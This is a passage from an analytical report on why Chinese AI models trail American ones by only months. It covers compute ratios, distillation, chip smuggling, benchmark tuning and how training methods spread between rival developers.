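The same equation shows why automation could hurt a follower. If two countries have equally many human researchers but one has ten times the experiment compute, that country makes progress 10^0.45 times as fast, or about 2.8 times. The follower could make up for this with 6.6 times as many researchers. Once AI systems do all the research, the supply of labour also depends on chips, and China's supply of talented people would no longer offset any of its disadvantage in compute. With equally good AI, a country with ten times the compute has ten times as many AI researchers and ten times the experiments, so under the equation it makes progress ten times as fast.

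The real advantage should be smaller, because researchers who work in parallel often repeat one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in its model of automated research, so doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Adding copies of one AI may lead to more duplication than adding the same number of people, because the copies tend to have similar ideas.

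The leader will probably also have better AI researchers. Epoch AI thinks that leading companies could widen their lead in capability by running more of the best models, even if the gap in compute stays the same.

Automation could still help a follower if it lets the follower learn more from each experiment. A good AI researcher might find the error in an experiment before it wastes a week of chip time, predict which ideas will fail, or design a small test that shows how a method will behave at full size. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, this would raise x. The leader's AI could do all this too, but the savings may help a developer that has run out of chips more than one that still has spare capacity for experiments. If the savings were large enough, good ideas would be the only scarce input, and the follower would need just enough compute to run some excellent AI researchers.

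No public evidence shows that this has happened. OpenAI's agents have been associated with more experiments, and high-level planning is still a tiny part of their output. For now, automation seems more likely to widen the research gap than to close it.

### An algorithm that AI discovered

Some discoveries need no experiments on models. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI found a new algorithm for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the compute in training. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows each. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. On 24 November OpenAI released a second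 paper, whose main theorem is that no method can do better.

Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing, so it has no known use in training. For tables with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, and a thousandfold saving in the main operation of AI training would be more than enough to close the gap between China and America. But the exponent describes only how the number of steps grows as the tables become extremely large. It leaves out a constant multiplier, which can be so big that the method is slower than the ordinary one at any size people use. It also ignores the time spent moving data, and AI chips have circuits designed for the ordinary method.

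The result shows that AI can find algorithms that decades of human work had missed. Proofs suit AI especially well because a computer can check each step, so the search takes inference compute but doesn't require training test models. A Chinese developer with a sufficiently good AI could run the same kind of search, though with fewer copies of the AI.

Outside researchers also quickly rebuilt the October result once OpenAI had published it. OpenAI's original proof did not give an explicit version of the method, but by the end of that month *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) had each given one.

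AI has also found improvements that do help in training, but the known ones are much smaller. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025 that found ways to reduce language model training time by 1%.

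## Why Chinese models trail by months despite far fewer chips

If capability depended on compute alone, the best Chinese models would trail the best American ones by about two years, the time the world's AI compute takes to grow tenfold. Most independent measurements put the lag at four to eight months. People who think algorithms can replace chips take the shorter lag as a sign that algorithms are already doing so. Those who think compute decides the outcome suspect that China has more American chips, or gets more help from American models, than it appears to.

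### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the four-month lag is a rough guide to China's position.

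The US government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). To compare models, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school exams:

chance that a model solves a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, on a scale where a model solves a task half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty. It then found when an American model had first reached the ability of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) repeats this analysis for a model from Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai.

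The most disputed case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), measures its lag on two indexes, one from Epoch and one from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

| Chinese models | Date | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at each time | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch's index | 7 on average |
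| DeepSeek V4-Pro | May 2026 | CAISI | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | May 2026 | DeepSeek's own results | 2 |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | Epoch's index | 4 on average |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CAISI | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Epoch's index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 |

In November 2026 Dan Wang's estimate was still six to nine months.

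Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, reports the gap as a percentage of performance. Its figures were 10 to 15% on average over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash.

As with the MMLU-Pro scores, such a gap can shrink without the follower catching up. If the leader's score rises from 60% to 90% and the follower's from 51% to 87%, the gap falls from 15% to about 3% of the leader's score, but the leader's odds of solving a task only fall from 1.4 to 1.3 times the follower's. Bloomberg's series may also reflect real progress, but it can't be converted into months.

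The size of the measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Short coding problems and agent tasks, which Chinese developers have worked on heavily, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The American lead on that index had already shrunk from more than a year to under three months by mid-2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025). Kimi K3 does much worse in other areas. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to between steps 28 and 29.

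The lag in months also depends on whether one looks backward or forward. Most figures give the time since an American model was as good as the Chinese one is now. The alternative is to estimate how long China will take to match today's best American model. The answers differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of 8 points on Epoch's index along with the four-month lag, but Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

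### The estimate of four to seven times

In May 2026, after a week visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies, Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View estimated that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. The estimate appears in *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of their essay.

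Azhar and Petrovic start with the stock of chips. America had about three times as much AI compute as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026, so at the end of 2025 China had roughly as much as America had two years earlier. They then assume that half of China's compute is used to serve customers. That leaves Chinese developers with about as much for training as American developers had in mid-2023, so with the same methods their models should be at least two years behind. DeepSeek put the actual lag at three to six months, and CAISI put it at eight months.

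One way to convert the missing months into a multiple of compute is to use the rate at which compute grows. At 3.3 times a year, being eight months behind instead of 24 is equivalent to having 3.3^(16/12), or about 4.9, times the compute. Being six months behind is equivalent to having 6 times the compute. Both multiples are within the range that Azhar and Petrovic give.

But the prediction of two years assumes that training methods don't improve. A Chinese developer that has the compute of 2023 still uses the methods of 2025, many of which American developers invented or use as well. These shared improvements shorten the lag in months, because the leader was using worse methods when it had that little compute. If both sides improve at the same rate, then:

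months behind = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly growth in efficiency)

With a tenfold compute gap and compute growing 3.3 times a year, this gives:

| Shared growth in efficiency per year | Predicted lag |
|---|---|
| None | 23 months |
| 3 times | 12 months |
| 10 times | 8 months |

Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress was tenfold a year. If that is right, a country with a tenth of the compute and no special advantage should be about eight months behind, which is what CAISI measured. If progress is threefold a year, that country should be about twelve months behind. An advantage of a little over twofold would explain the four-month difference, whether it came from better algorithms, American models or uncounted chips.

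So a lag of months is much less surprising than it looks, and it is weak evidence that China has algorithms America lacks. The formula can't show whether it does, because the predicted lag is very sensitive to the compute ratio. If the leading American developer has only 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, as Parrack estimates, the predicted lag is four to seven months. With Liang's ratio of 20 to 1, it is 10 to 16 months. The formula also assumes that Chinese developers get each new method as soon as American ones do, and any delay would make the lag longer.

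The figure for customer use is also uncertain. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that China processes about 300 trillion tokens a day, but the official figure for March, cited in the translation, is 140 trillion. If serving customers takes less compute than Azhar and Petrovic assume, Chinese developers have more left for training and are less efficient than the estimate suggests.

### How much is real efficiency

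Chinese developers have found techniques that save compute, such as latent and sparse attention. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, attributes them to a shortage of chips. In an interview for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he said that Chinese developers had cut the complexity of attention calculations tenfold, while American developers at first put more compute into an inefficient technique.

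These methods mostly make models cheaper to run, so they explain low prices better than they explain a short lag. Even the size of the price advantage depends on which American model is used for comparison. Azhar and Petrovic compared V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which cost 11 times as much per input token and 28 times as much per output token. CAISI found Opus 4.6 clearly stronger than V4-Pro, and instead compared V4-Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4-Pro's advantage in that comparison was modest. It was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

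Kimi K3 is a poor example of getting strong results from less compute. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Pro. scaling01 infers from remarks by the chief executive of the coding company Cursor that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion, and says Kimi K3 needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer. Estimates of American models' sizes are partly guesswork, but if they are about right, Moonshot came close to the frontier by building a larger model, as we would expect if compute is the deciding factor.

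Moonshot then struggled to serve Kimi K3. Within four days of announcing the model, the company stopped taking new subscribers because it was short of compute (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

### How distillation works and what it saves

In the strict sense, distillation trains a small "student" model to match a "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible next token, which requires access to the teacher's internals. A company that can only buy the teacher's answers uses a simpler method. It sends the teacher many questions, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token. It can also use the teacher to grade its own model's work.

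Distillation saves compute mainly by letting the student model skip the trial and error of reinforcement learning. The student can immediately imitate the teacher model's worked solution, even to a problem it could not have solved alone.

DeepSeek did this with its own models. It used its reasoning model R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and Epoch AI compares the results. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions:

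| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student has a fifth of R1's active parameters and scores only 4.5 points lower on MATH, but 22 points lower on GPQA and 24 lower on AIME. Epoch AI calculates that reaching a given score without distillation would take several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA, and more than a hundred times as much on MATH. That gap is a reason for caution, because copying a narrow skill takes a student far less compute than copying general ability.

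Evidence on broader ability suggests that distillation saves less. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation saved at most a factor of six. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI probably distilled from a larger model, preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. However, GPT-5 mini does worse when it has to recall facts.

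Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, less than a three-thousandth of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. But the student model still needs its own pretraining. Qwen 32B has almost as many active parameters as R1, so its pretraining took almost as much compute per token as R1's. Students also need their own reinforcement learning to reason well in many different settings.

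If distillation helps a Chinese developer as much as tripling its compute would, then by the formula above it cuts four to six months from the lag caused by a tenfold compute gap. That would make it one of the largest single reasons the lag is so short, although Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold yearly progress may already include some of the benefit.

### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what it takes to distil R1.

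On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader accusation, that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had bought subscriptions to American models in bulk and trained on the outputs. According to Osmonbekov, the agencies said the companies had taken "capabilities worth billions" since 2024, and that this had allowed DeepSeek to understate what V3 cost to train. In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

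China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless" and credited the country's own research. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its paper on R1. The company's researchers said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though the web pages in its training data may have included some AI-generated text.

Anthropic can see who uses its models, and the intelligence agencies have evidence that outsiders lack, so at least some of these companies probably did what they are accused of. But none of the accusers has published a measurement of how much worse Chinese models would be without American outputs. scaling01 looked for indirect evidence and found that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. scaling01 concedes that this could also be because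 catching up is easier than leading, or because the comparison picks out the two Chinese companies that improved fastest.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The short lag would be less surprising if China has more American chips than analysts count. Using the top of Epoch AI's range of estimates for chip smuggling instead of the bottom shrinks a tenfold compute gap to less than sixfold, which would shorten the predicted lag by two to three months.

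Trade statistics suggest that many AI chips reach China through other countries. Taiwan records where its exporters send servers, while China records where its imports were made. A server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of this server trade is 75 times higher in China's figures than in Taiwan's. Some of these are ordinary servers that need no licence. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only makes sense if many contained AI chips.

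Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which was mostly legal until November 2026. Azhar and Petrovic include data centres in Malaysia and Singapore when they describe China's compute, so rented chips can't explain much of the efficiency they found. Smuggled chips could explain that efficiency to the extent that they are missing from the figures.

### Flattering tests and unreleased models

Some of the apparent catching up may come from developers who tune their models to well-known benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results and included two that aren't public:

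| Test | Public? | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% |

GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. It matches the newer Opus 4.8 on GPQA but scores 42% on PortBench to Opus 4.8's 61%.

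This doesn't prove that Chinese developers tune more than American ones. The two non-public tests are also harder, and hard tests show differences between models more clearly. But even measured in odds, Opus 4.6's advantage over V4-Pro is about twofold on both non-public tests and at most 1.3-fold on the public ones. Tuning probably explains much of the difference between a lag of two months and one of eight, but not why the lag is eight months instead of two years.

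The other distortion comes from the unreleased American models that Tang Jie pointed to. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview by late February 2026, and the company announced it in April with limited access. scaling01 estimates its score on Epoch's index at 161, compared with about 155.5 for Kimi K3. If Chinese models keep improving at their recent rate, they will reach 161 around March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. That lag is about twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3.

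Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have less compute for building models they don't sell. If much of China's progress comes from distillation, Chinese developers should be further behind unreleased American models, which are hard to distil, than behind public ones.

### The tightening of November 2026

The US government and American AI companies are now cutting off two of China's possible sources of help. On 19 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres, including those abroad, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Suppliers were already nervous. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks have paused loans for related projects, and that some data centre operators with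 Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to collect their models' outputs. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these restrictions and US chip curbs are delaying new flagship models at Z.ai and DeepSeek, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) says in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

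A nine-month lag would be only slightly longer than the one CAISI measured for V4-Pro in May, but about double Kimi K3's lag on Epoch's index. Moonshot's own forecast implies a longer lag. A model that is five months behind at release is 11 months behind when its successor arrives six months later, or 17 months behind if the successor takes a year. Other Chinese companies would release models in between, so the country's lag should grow by less than Moonshot's.

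The compute ratio gives a rough estimate of the chip rule's effect on its own. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027, strict enforcement of all the controls doubles the compute gap. That would add two to four months to the lag, though not immediately, because Chinese developers keep the chips they already own. If the lag on non-public tests grew by much more than that within a year, distillation would be the more likely cause.

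Comparing companies would be more informative than looking at the national average. If rented chips kept China close, the companies that relied most on foreign data centres should slow down the most, releasing their models later but not making them much worse. If distillation kept China close, the six companies that the federal agencies named should fall behind other Chinese developers, first in skills such as long coding tasks, for which American models' outputs are good training data. Efficiency would be the best explanation if the lag stayed under about eight months through 2027 while both restrictions held and smuggling fell.

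Two other results would be easy to misread. Chinese models might keep their scores on public benchmarks but do worse on non-public ones, which would suggest they were tuned for the public tests. The lag might also jump because an American company released a model it had been holding back, even though nothing had changed in China.

The restrictions on chips and on distillation arrived together, so their effects will be hard to separate. Companies also have reasons to blame delays on Washington instead of on their own mistakes. An early sign will be Moonshot's next flagship, which would come out around January 2027 on the usual six-month schedule.

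## How ideas spread between competing AI developers

The formula that predicts China's lag from its compute assumes that both countries get each new method at the same time. In practice, a method takes a while to reach a rival even when no government is trying to hide it. Until it does, only the inventor benefits, whether American or Chinese.

### How fast secrets leak in other industries

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield made one of the first systematic measurements of how quickly firms learn about their rivals' technology, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

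A rival that understands a process still has to build it before benefiting, which adds to the delay. A year's delay also matters more in AI than in most industries. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a developer whose rivals are always a year behind on methods has a threefold advantage over them, or a tenfold advantage if methods improve tenfold a year.

### When several developers find the same thing

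A rival can also discover the method independently. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are working on the problem. His evidence was the thousands of cases in which scientists independently made the same discovery. For example, *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and that others made them again.

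Merton cautioned that historians know which scientists solved a problem but usually not how many tried and failed, so nobody can say how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely.

Later measurements suggest that most discoveries have no second discoverer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several of them and concludes that an ordinary research project has about a 2 to 3% chance of being beaten to publication by someone doing the same work. If a scientist abandoned an idea and that chance applied every year afterward, the idea would more likely than not still be unpublished after 20 years. At 10% a year, which Clancy uses as an example for an important idea, the chance of it still being unpublished would fall to 12%.

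Important ideas attract far more researchers. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins gets almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found a similar pattern in more than 40 million papers, with a small number of discoveries made many times over. Its results support Merton's main argument but not his statistical model.

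Every AI developer wants a cheaper way to train models, so many are looking for one at any time. The Chinchilla scaling laws are an example. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before DeepMind published them in 2022. If this account is right, both companies kept quiet about a method that was as useful as having several times the compute for the largest models, but neither had it exclusively. A breakthrough is more likely to stay exclusive if other developers don't see in advance why the idea would matter.

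A country with less compute also has a better chance of catching up if the two sides stop reading each other's work. During the First World War, the share of citations to scientists on the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew further apart each year. The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. In 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis described a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody he asked in America could solve. Soviet scientists turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems.

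### Papers and open-weight models

A company's paper describes a method but usually leaves out most of the failed attempts, the exact training data and anything the company considers too valuable to share.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* studied how other developers caught up with GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. Most of the ideas they needed were public, but a shortage of compute, and then of skilled staff, held them back. Rethink Priorities estimates that if the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws behind it hadn't been published, anyone else would have taken about six months to discover either, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

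Developers can also slow rivals down by publishing late. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months and that DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher, a large language model, by nine months.

Anyone can see exactly how the developer of an open-weight model arranged the network, including the number of experts and the type of attention. They can also run the model, change it and measure how much each part contributes. But they can't tell from the parameters which data the developer used, which settings it tried or which training runs failed. Buck notes that developers of open-weight models keep their data mixes secret. This may matter a great deal to a rival that wants to build a better model, since small models in Patel and Han's experiments gained more from newer data than from newer model recipes. Buck, however, doesn't think the secrecy matters much.

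### What a product gives away

Anyone who can use a model can see its price and measure its ability and speed. Outsiders can sometimes estimate its size too. For example, Epoch AI uses the speed of OpenAI's mini models to guess that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Rivals can also train on a model's answers, which gives them some of its abilities without revealing the method that produced those abilities.

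Rivals can't see why a model is better. A higher score could come from a new algorithm, better data or a larger training run, and a rival that guesses wrong will use its compute to copy the wrong thing. Buck expects the reason to become harder to work out as companies sell complete applications, such as research assistants and coding agents, in which users see less of what the model is doing.

Competitors also learn nothing from a product until customers can use it. Buck says OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1's abilities secret for about ten months. Competition seems to have shortened these delays. Anthropic, for example, published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after its staff began using the model.

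### People who change jobs

Researchers who join a rival company bring much of the knowledge that papers leave out. Andrew Ng (2025), in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, writes that American companies spend huge sums recruiting people who might know the "secret sauce" behind a competitor's model. He concludes that knowledge circulates among these companies, "but at high cost and slowly". He thinks it spreads faster in China, where companies publish more and also poach each other's staff.

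Companies in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, have little power to stop employees from joining a competitor. State law voids agreements that forbid it, and since 2024 this has included agreements signed in other states.

Researchers who change jobs probably carry less knowledge between countries than within them. Researchers move in both directions between developers with a lot of compute and those with little, but Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. So these moves may take more knowledge from China to America than the other way round.

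### Why xAI could not prove its case

A lawsuit between two American companies shows how hard it is to prove that know-how moved with an employee. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI took confidential information, including source code, when xAI employees left to join OpenAI. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the final version of the lawsuit in June 2026 and said it would be "futile" to continue.

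Lin had already dismissed an earlier version of the lawsuit in February. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to "any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI then asked for six months to look for evidence, but Lin refused because a company should investigate before it sues.

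By the end, the case rested on xAI's allegation that Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers, had disclosed in one recruiting presentation how the company trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning and other late-stage methods. Beck Reed Riden's *File first, pay later* (2026), by the trade-secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler, explains why Lin found this inadequate.

xAI had to show that OpenAI's staff knew, or had reason to know, that they were hearing trade secrets. It relied on a slide marked "confidential", but the word could have referred to Li's promise to keep the recruitment itself private. And even if Li did disclose secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had listened. The law requires a company to do something active to acquire a secret. Asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't encouraging theft either, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*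 (2026) reports. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal fees.

Apple sued OpenAI the same month with more specific allegations. Apple says a former engineer kept a company laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI, and that an OpenAI executive asked candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews. Apple hasn't proved any of this, but files and parts leave traces a court can examine. An engineer who remembers that a certain way of scoring answers makes training unstable can use that knowledge at a new company without leaving such traces.

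The dismissal is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI learned anything useful from xAI's former staff, but it does suggest that a developer can't rely on the courts to keep a method exclusive. Its chances would be even worse against a Chinese company. Tishler told the *New York Times* that even a clear ban on copying models through distillation would probably have little effect in China, because so much of the copying happens outside the United States.

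### Talk between rivals

Engineers at competing firms also ask each other for help. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of the know-how they need is too specialised to appear in any publication. Working it out themselves takes time and money, and the people most likely to have it often work for a competitor.

Ideas also spread when AI researchers talk to each other. Buck often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and researchers occasionally volunteer what sound like important secrets. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

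Gossip may reveal that a method works, or roughly what it is, but seldom includes the code, the data or the exact settings. It also spreads more easily among people who live near each other. Many AI researchers at competing companies live in San Francisco, while DeepSeek is in Hangzhou. A secret from a Chinese company is therefore less likely than one from Anthropic to reach OpenAI through a conversation between friends.

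### How long copying has taken

The best-documented cases give copying lags from less than a month to almost two years:

| Original | Follower | Time after announcement | What the follower had to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, a better model | 7 months | Paper |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate replica | 23 months | Paper and open-source tools |
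| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, slightly less accurate | 7 months | Outline of the design |
| o1, September 2024 | Anthropic's internal version | 2 weeks (hearsay) | Announcement, perhaps talk |
| o1, September 2024 | Preview of DeepSeek-R1 | 2 months | Announcement and product |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | Announcement and product |
| OpenAI's matrix multiplication result, October 2026 | Two explicit versions by outside researchers | Less than 1 month | Published proof |

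Lags measured from public releases can overstate how long followers took to catch up, because followers keep secrets too. DeepMind had trained Gopher by December 2020 but didn't publish the paper until a year later, so for most of 2021 outsiders couldn't know that anyone had matched GPT-3. But the table can't include methods that their inventors have successfully kept secret, so it probably makes copying look faster than it usually is.

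The team behind RoseTTAFold, the near-copy of AlphaFold 2, knew that DeepMind's system used attention, predicted a protein's shape directly from groups of related sequences, and had a component that handled shapes consistently however they were rotated. They didn't know the exact design, the errors that DeepMind trained the system to minimise or its other training techniques. They trained their version on 64 chips for four weeks and published it on the same day that DeepMind revealed the details.

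Replicating GPT-3 took much longer, even though OpenAI had published its method. Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on compute for its replica, OPT-175B, including $1.7 million on the final training run. OpenAI had spent about $49 million on GPT-3, including $12 million on the final run. Meta's replica cost about an eighth as much, partly because chips had improved, but Meta still spent about three quarters of the money on trial and error and earlier experiments, roughly the same share as OpenAI.

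Even well-funded developers can be slow to adopt an idea if they don't think it is worth the trouble. DeepMind and Google had the chips, data and engineers to build something like GPT-3, and Rethink Priorities thinks they mainly lacked the insight that such a model would be useful. Meta was still training dense models seven years after Google published its mixture-of-experts design. A country could keep an advantage for years without secrecy if its rival underestimated the idea behind it.

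### What outsiders knew about o1

When OpenAI announced o1, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step before answering. It published charts showing that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It also published several complete examples of the model's reasoning, though customers saw only summaries.

OpenAI didn't say how it scored the reasoning, what problems it used or how it kept the training stable. Outsiders had several plausible ideas, such as training a second model to grade every step or having the model itself search through many possible next steps, as chess programs do.

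DeepSeek tried both and reported in its R1 paper that neither had worked well. It found that a simpler method was enough, which was to give a strong base model problems whose answers a program could check and reward it for correct answers. The first version's score on a mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71% without any human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek then added a few thousand examples to make the reasoning easier to read. It was well prepared to test the idea because it already had GRPO, which it had published seven months before o1 came out.

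OpenAI's announcement helped other developers because they learned which approach to try. Suppose a developer has 20 ideas that might produce a breakthrough, but only one works, and it takes up to five attempts to get that one right. Without a hint, the developer may need 100 attempts. If it learns only that a rival has succeeded, it may still need 100, but it has a good reason to make them. If it also learns which idea worked, it needs at most five.

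A developer that knows an idea has worked elsewhere will also interpret failure differently. After o1, teams had reason to blame a disappointing reinforcement learning experiment on their own mistakes and try again, rather than conclude, as they might have before, that the idea was bad. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had shown that it was possible.

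A rumour is much less useful to rivals than a demonstration. News of an OpenAI project called Q*, which Buck treats as an early form of o1, had leaked by November 2023, but no rival released a comparable reasoning model before o1. DeepSeek-R1 came out 14 months after the leak but only four months after OpenAI announced o1, so most of OpenAI's head start came before the announcement. A developer may also not realise that its rivals lack a method it has found. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed during this period that other companies already knew the method behind o1.

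### How much is left to leak

Buck thinks AI companies have few important algorithmic secrets, mainly because open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones despite being trained with less compute and worse data. Buck's median guess is that working at a leading company would be as informative as seeing two and a half months into the future. Staff at these companies gave similar estimates.

That figure is less relevant to China than it seems, because it measures how useful the information is for making AI safe. Buck considers the known changes to model design since the first GPT unimportant for safety work, but some of them save a lot of compute. Buck also hears a lot of gossip that a developer in China would miss. He acknowledges that distillation makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than the methods behind them are.

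Others think the most important knowledge is what companies no longer publish. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company could keep an advantage through private data, secret algorithms or improvements that work only with its own combination of models, chips and software. A rival might gain little from learning about that last kind of improvement. Anthropic apparently thinks it has something to protect, since it removed information from METR's report on its research that could have helped other developers.

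The large sums that companies pay for each other's researchers also suggest that developers have valuable secrets, but less clearly, because a company may be paying for a researcher's talent instead. The differences in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between developers are also ambiguous. Models from the same developer differ widely too, so even a company that knows all its own secrets can't always get good results from them.

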